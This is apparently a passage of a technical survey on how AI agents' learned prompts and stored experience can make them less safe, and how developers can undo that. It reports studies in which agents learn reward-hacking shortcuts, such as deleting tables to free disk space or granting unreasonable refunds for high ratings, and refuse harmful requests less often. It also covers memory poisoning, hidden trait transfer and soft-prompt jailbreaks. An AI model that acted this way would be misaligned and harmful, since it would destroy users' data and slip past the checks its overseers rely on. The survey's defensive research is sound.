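A developer can stop a learned prompt's influence at any time by unloading it. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest is much harder, and usually means retraining the prompt from records the developer must have kept. Bad lessons are also easy to acquire, because an agent can learn them from attempts that everyone counted as successes.

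### How bad experience gets in

Bad experience can be a shortcut that scored well. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and deletes old database tables. An automatic check that measures only free space will record a success. EvoSC trains its prompt only on successful attempts, so it would learn from this one as readily as from good work. Bad experience can also be a mistaken lesson, like the note about a cave that kept Claude from reaching the next city in *Pokémon Red*.

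Outsiders can also plant text through the web pages, emails and documents an agent reads, and anything the agent saves from them can affect later tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) only partly protect against planted memories. According to *MemPoison* (2026), checking each record as the agent saves it often catches directly harmful ones but misses those that do harm only in combination with others or in a particular later situation. If a developer trains a learned prompt on such records, the agent no longer retrieves them as notes, so a filter that checks notes at lookup can't catch them.

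Finally, a trajectory can contain private data, such as a customer's address, that the agent needed for one task and the developer later has to delete.

### Agents that become less safe as they remember more

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary work can make an agent less safe. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on real software repairs and wrote down strategies from its attempts, while the model's weights stayed the same. Without these strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them in its context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

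Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat an action that had earned good feedback in the past when it was wrong for the new request. They invented 40 such histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One medical agent offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading history in more than 60% of cases, and none behaved unsafely without it. Because the histories were written to make the old action tempting, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often this happens in practice.

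In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Models that trained their own weights on self-generated tasks declined gradually instead.

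In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three tests. On web tasks, for example, the share carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-8B. In a second version of the experiment, it rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o. Extra text alone can change a model's behaviour, so they also tested GPT-4o with extra instructions of the same length in place of the experience. The share was then only 38%, so the content of the experience caused the increase.

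They also read through the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved routines for completing tasks, which pushed the agent to act when it should have refused. But in 18% to 39% of the cases on household tasks, depending on the model, the experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. This made the agent more able to complete a harmful task, but not necessarily more willing. Adding records of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests.

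All of these agents kept their experience as text. A prompt trained only on successful actions would probably pick up the same tendency to act, with no refusals to balance it. The success rates that Yu and colleagues report for EvoSC can't show whether this happened.

Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A developer could add the same instruction alongside a learned prompt, but it may have less effect there because the model has no passage of text to recognise as a memory and set aside.

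### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who discovers a bad habit might filter the training data, discarding every example that shows the habit. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) why this may not be enough. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

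*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains most of the effect. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal vectors in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student learns to reproduce those numbers partly by acquiring a similar shift, which also affects what it writes about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, so the effect mostly occurs between copies of one model.

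*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes earlier work that traced the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would write different things. Those tokens can be ordinary digits, so a filter that looks for mentions of cats would miss them.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they retrained all the weights. One Qwen student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9% of the time when the system prompt was empty. The untrained model named them 8.9% of the time. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

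Work on learned prompts suggests that this conclusion is too narrow. EvoSC uses the same frozen model as teacher and student, which is the main condition for the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out that the number experiment is a form of context distillation, so training a prompt on the numbers can lower the average loss only by making the prompt act more like the teacher's hidden instruction. They trained soft prompts of 128 vectors on 10,000 filtered answers, using a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. They then had the model put each soft prompt into words, keeping the sentences that best predicted the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. Used as an ordinary system prompt, this text made the model choose that animal 88% of the time, compared with 5% under Qwen's default prompt. The vectors had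 clearly absorbed the trait, but these scores measure the text's effect, not how strongly the soft prompt itself changes the model's answers.

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, used a trained prefix to detect a preference that a model rarely showed. They gave Llama 3.2 3B a preference for the soft drink Fanta that rarely appeared unless the topic came up. They then trained a prefix of 16 positions to make the original Llama imitate the altered one on 5,000 unrelated requests. An auditing agent that didn't know what to look for found the preference in 33% of sessions with the altered model and in 100% of sessions with the original model and the prefix. When LoRA adapters with five to ten times as many parameters replaced the prefix, the agent found the preference in 47% of sessions.

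Talaei and colleagues argue that a small prefix can hold the strongest consistent pattern, here the preference, but not the many small adjustments that kept it hidden. The preference was strongest at 16 positions and weaker with both shorter and longer prefixes. They propose using this to expose hidden traits, but a prefix trained from a model with an unknown flaw could also bring out that flaw.

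Learned prompts may even be more prone to this than adapters. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama students trained with LoRA barely picked up the animal preferences, but soft prompts trained on the same data did pick them up. Both papers on learned prompts used small models, and neither used agents' trajectories. The preferences in Hu and colleagues' number and prefix experiments were harmless, though a separate test included harmful traits.

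For an agent, it is safer to remove the bad trajectories from what the teacher reads and have the teacher choose all its actions again. Deleting only the visibly bad actions leaves thousands of others that the same teacher chose under the same influence. SoftSkill should be less exposed to this influence because it trains Qwen on text from GPT-5.5, a different model. Using a different model doesn't fully protect it, though, since Hu and colleagues describe ways of selecting data that carry a trait between unrelated models.

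### Unloading the prompt or going back to an older one

Unloading a learned prompt restores the frozen model exactly, because training never changed its weights. Correcting a model whose weights have changed is less reliable. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had become less safe through self-training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

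However, unloading the prompt doesn't undo what the agent did while the prompt was loaded. The current session's cached keys and values still depend on the prompt because later tokens attended to it, so the developer has to restart the session or recompute the cache. Notes and trajectories from that time also remain stored and can pass the habit on.

The developer can instead return to an earlier version of the prompt. This works well for sudden failures like the one in the refund simulation, where restoring a copy from round 50 would lose only ten rounds of learning. When the decline is slow, there is no obvious version to return to, so the developer would need to run safety tests after every update. A year of daily copies of EvoSC's 160 KiB prompt would take only about 57 MiB of storage.

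If the developer wants to keep using a doubtful prompt, the agent can make each decision twice, once with the prompt and once without it, as ELM does before its verifier chooses an answer. For dangerous actions, the software could require the two decisions to agree. Suppose the prompt raises the chance of a needless deletion from 1% to 40%. If the two decisions are independent, the agent chooses the deletion both times in only 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.4% of cases. Requiring agreement also blocks some necessary deletions. If the agent would choose a necessary deletion 90% of the time in one case and 70% in the other, only 63% go ahead automatically, and a person has to decide the rest.

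Training can also discourage unwanted changes, as ScopeMem's penalty does. Over 3,009 steps in their main tests, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that ScopeMem still broke 95 correct decisions, compared with 139 for Mem-W. A developer could apply the same idea to safety by adding requests u that the frozen model refuses:

loss = distillation loss + λ · Σᵤ KL( π(· | u) ‖ π(· | P, u) )

A larger λ keeps the agent closer to its original refusals. But the penalty can only preserve the safety the frozen model already had. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' web tests, the seven models carried out 17% to 65% of harmful requests even before they had any experience.

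### Why one lesson can't simply be struck out

Imagine a learned prompt that consists of a single number p. One lesson pulls it towards 0 and another towards 4, so training minimizes

(p − 0)² + (p − 4)²

and arrives at p = 2. No part of the 2 belongs to the second lesson. In a case this simple, someone who still had both lessons could work out that p would be 0 without the second. EvoSC's prompt for Llama 3.1 8B has 81,920 numbers, and each training step changes them according to

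new P = P − (step size) × (slope of the loss at P)

The slope at each training step depends on the current prompt P, which every earlier step has altered. If step 40 came from a bad trajectory, a developer could subtract the change made at that step, but the later steps would still have started from a prompt that included it. To get the prompt that training would have produced without the trajectory, the developer has to rerun the training without it.

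There is little evidence on faster ways to remove a lesson from a prefix or soft prompt. The closest work, *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), trains a soft prompt to make a frozen model behave as if it had forgotten some of its training data. A developer might likewise train a second prompt to counteract a bad lesson in the first, but the lesson would remain in the first prompt and could affect the agent again whenever the second was missing or failed.

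Keeping experience in separate prompts avoids much of this difficulty. Deleting one of ELM's prompts should remove everything learned from the problem it was trained on, though Dorovatas and colleagues don't test this. The drawback is that a prompt trained on one attempt can't capture a pattern that shows up only across many attempts.

A compromise is to divide 500 trajectories into ten groups of 50 and train a prompt for each. One bad trajectory then means retraining one prompt on 50 records instead of 500. But if ten bad trajectories fall into the groups at random, they will affect

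10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 groups

on average, and most of the saving disappears. Grouping by kind of task would help, because a bad habit often comes from similar tasks.

### Deleting private data

When someone asks a company to delete their data, deleting the transcript isn't enough if a learned prompt was trained on it. Even a small prompt could still contain the data, since Kuratov and colleagues fitted more than 1,500 tokens of text into a single vector. Asking the agent for the data is a useful test, but if it doesn't give the person's address, a different question still might bring it out.

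The starting values can also leak information. ELM's soft prompts start as embeddings from the problem, and Eyuboglu and colleagues' best prefixes start as the keys and values of the document's opening tokens. If that text includes a name, the name is in the prompt before training begins. Khashabi and colleagues showed that training can change what a soft prompt does while its nearest words stay the same, so someone might be able to read the name from the trained vectors. Retraining must therefore use new starting values as well as new data.

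Deleting a person's data also conflicts with the other means of control. Earlier versions of the prompt kept for emergencies contain the same private data, so they must be deleted too. Retraining the prompt without one person's records requires everyone else's records. A company that deletes all its transcripts after training, perhaps to protect privacy, can therefore honour a later deletion request only by discarding the whole prompt.

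Written memory isn't automatically safer, because many systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it, to keep the history available for audits. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five such systems an old rule that permitted something harmful and a new rule that prohibited it. In two of them, Graphiti and mem0, a search returned both rules and ranked the old one first, although mem0 did this only with a non-default setting. The agent received both rules without the label marking the old one invalid, and took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records as the agent retrieves them and withholds those it can identify as revoked or contradictory. Marking records invalid is useful for outdated rules, but private data require deletion, including from summaries and search indexes.

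### Can a learned prompt override a written instruction?

The attention calculation doesn't give written instructions priority over trained vectors, and training a prefix can produce keys that attract more attention than any words would. A model usually follows a system prompt because it was trained to, and a learned prompt could weaken that tendency.

Indirect evidence suggests that a learned prompt could weaken a model's refusals. Laguna and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well when an irrelevant prefix was loaded. Hu and colleagues' method builds on LARGO, a technique for jailbreaking (getting a model past its refusals) that trains a soft prompt and then turns it into text. Trained vectors can therefore be used to attack refusals deliberately, but that doesn't show that a prompt trained on ordinary successful work would weaken them by accident.

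Another of Hu and colleagues' experiments is closer to what could happen by accident. They selected examples from ordinary preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. The examples looked unrelated to harm, but favoured answers that an instruction to be an evil AI would also favour. They trained soft prompts on these examples and had the models put the prompts into words. For one small model the text began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". An example from Llama 3.1 8B was much less clear, and an auditing model identified the trait from it in only 30% of attempts. Prompts trained on randomly chosen pairs almost never produced such text. The experiment shows what a soft prompt can learn from harmless-looking data, but it didn't measure whether the vectors themselves made the model refuse less.

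Shen and colleagues tested a similar conflict in written memory. In five of their nine scenarios, the system prompt prohibited the unsafe action, such as deleting backups, while an old record permitted it. The overall figure of more than 40% doesn't measure how often the record overrode the prohibition, because it also covers the four scenarios without one.

A developer can test a learned prompt directly by running the same tasks in four conditions, with and without the prompt and with and without a written prohibition. Suppose the agent deletes tables without a backup at these invented rates:

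| | No prohibition | Prohibition in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No learned prompt | 5% | 0% |
| Learned prompt | 60% | 20% |

Here the instruction still has a large effect, but the learned prompt overrides it one time in five. A developer who tested only the top row or only the left column would miss this. They should also run the same comparison on harmful requests, because a prompt can preserve one kind of restraint and weaken another.

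### Fixing a habit of deleting tables

Suppose a company's database agent has learned from 500 trajectories marked as successful. In ten of them, the disk was full, and the agent made room by deleting tables with "old" in their names. The automatic check measured only free space, so it marked all ten as successful. Months later, the agent deletes a table of tax records.

The first steps are the same wherever the experience is stored. The company takes away the agent's permission to delete tables, restores the lost data, and corrects the check so that it also looks for missing tables. Without the last step, the agent could learn the habit again. Then the repair depends on the kind of memory:

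| Step | Written memory | Learned prompt | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the habit | Withdraw the note about old tables | Unload the prompt | Load weights saved before the ten attempts |
| Find the source | Follow the note's links, or search the transcripts | Search the transcripts | Search the transcripts |
| Remove it | Delete the note, its copies and any summary that repeats it | Train a new prompt without the bad records | Repeat all later training without the bad records |
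| Check for damage | Confirm that useful notes on disk space remain | Compare the new prompt with the old one on ordinary tasks | Test ordinary tasks and general abilities |
| Lost in the meantime | One rule | Everything the prompt had taught | Everything learned since the saved version |

With written memory, the whole repair might take an hour. If the agent rereads old trajectories as well as notes, the company also has to remove the ten transcripts, or the agent could copy the habit from them.

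To fix the learned prompt, the company has to check more than the original ten trajectories. Suppose the agent completed another 200 tasks with the bad prompt loaded and deleted tables in 15 of them. The company must remove those 15 too, leaving 675 of 700 records. The other 185 new attempts look harmless but came from the affected agent. EvoSC's teacher reads such records but chooses its own actions, so any hidden trace of the bad prompt should matter less than in a method that trains directly on the recorded actions. If the company wants to be sure, it can leave out all 200 and train on the 490 good records from before.

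Weights are the hardest to repair if the company has kept training them, because it has to redo every update since the last clean version. Cortex has the same problem, because Zhang, He and colleagues train each update on a model that already contains the earlier ones. A separate LoRA adapter trained once on the 500 trajectories would be no harder to replace than the prompt.

Whichever memory it uses, the company then needs to test whether the habit is gone. If the agent still deletes tables with probability r, the chance of seeing no deletions in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so 300 tests without a deletion would be evidence that the rate is below about 1%. An agent that handles 50 full disks a day could still delete a table every other day at that rate. The company should therefore keep a rule outside the model that blocks any deletion without a recent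 backup, even if the repaired agent does well in testing.
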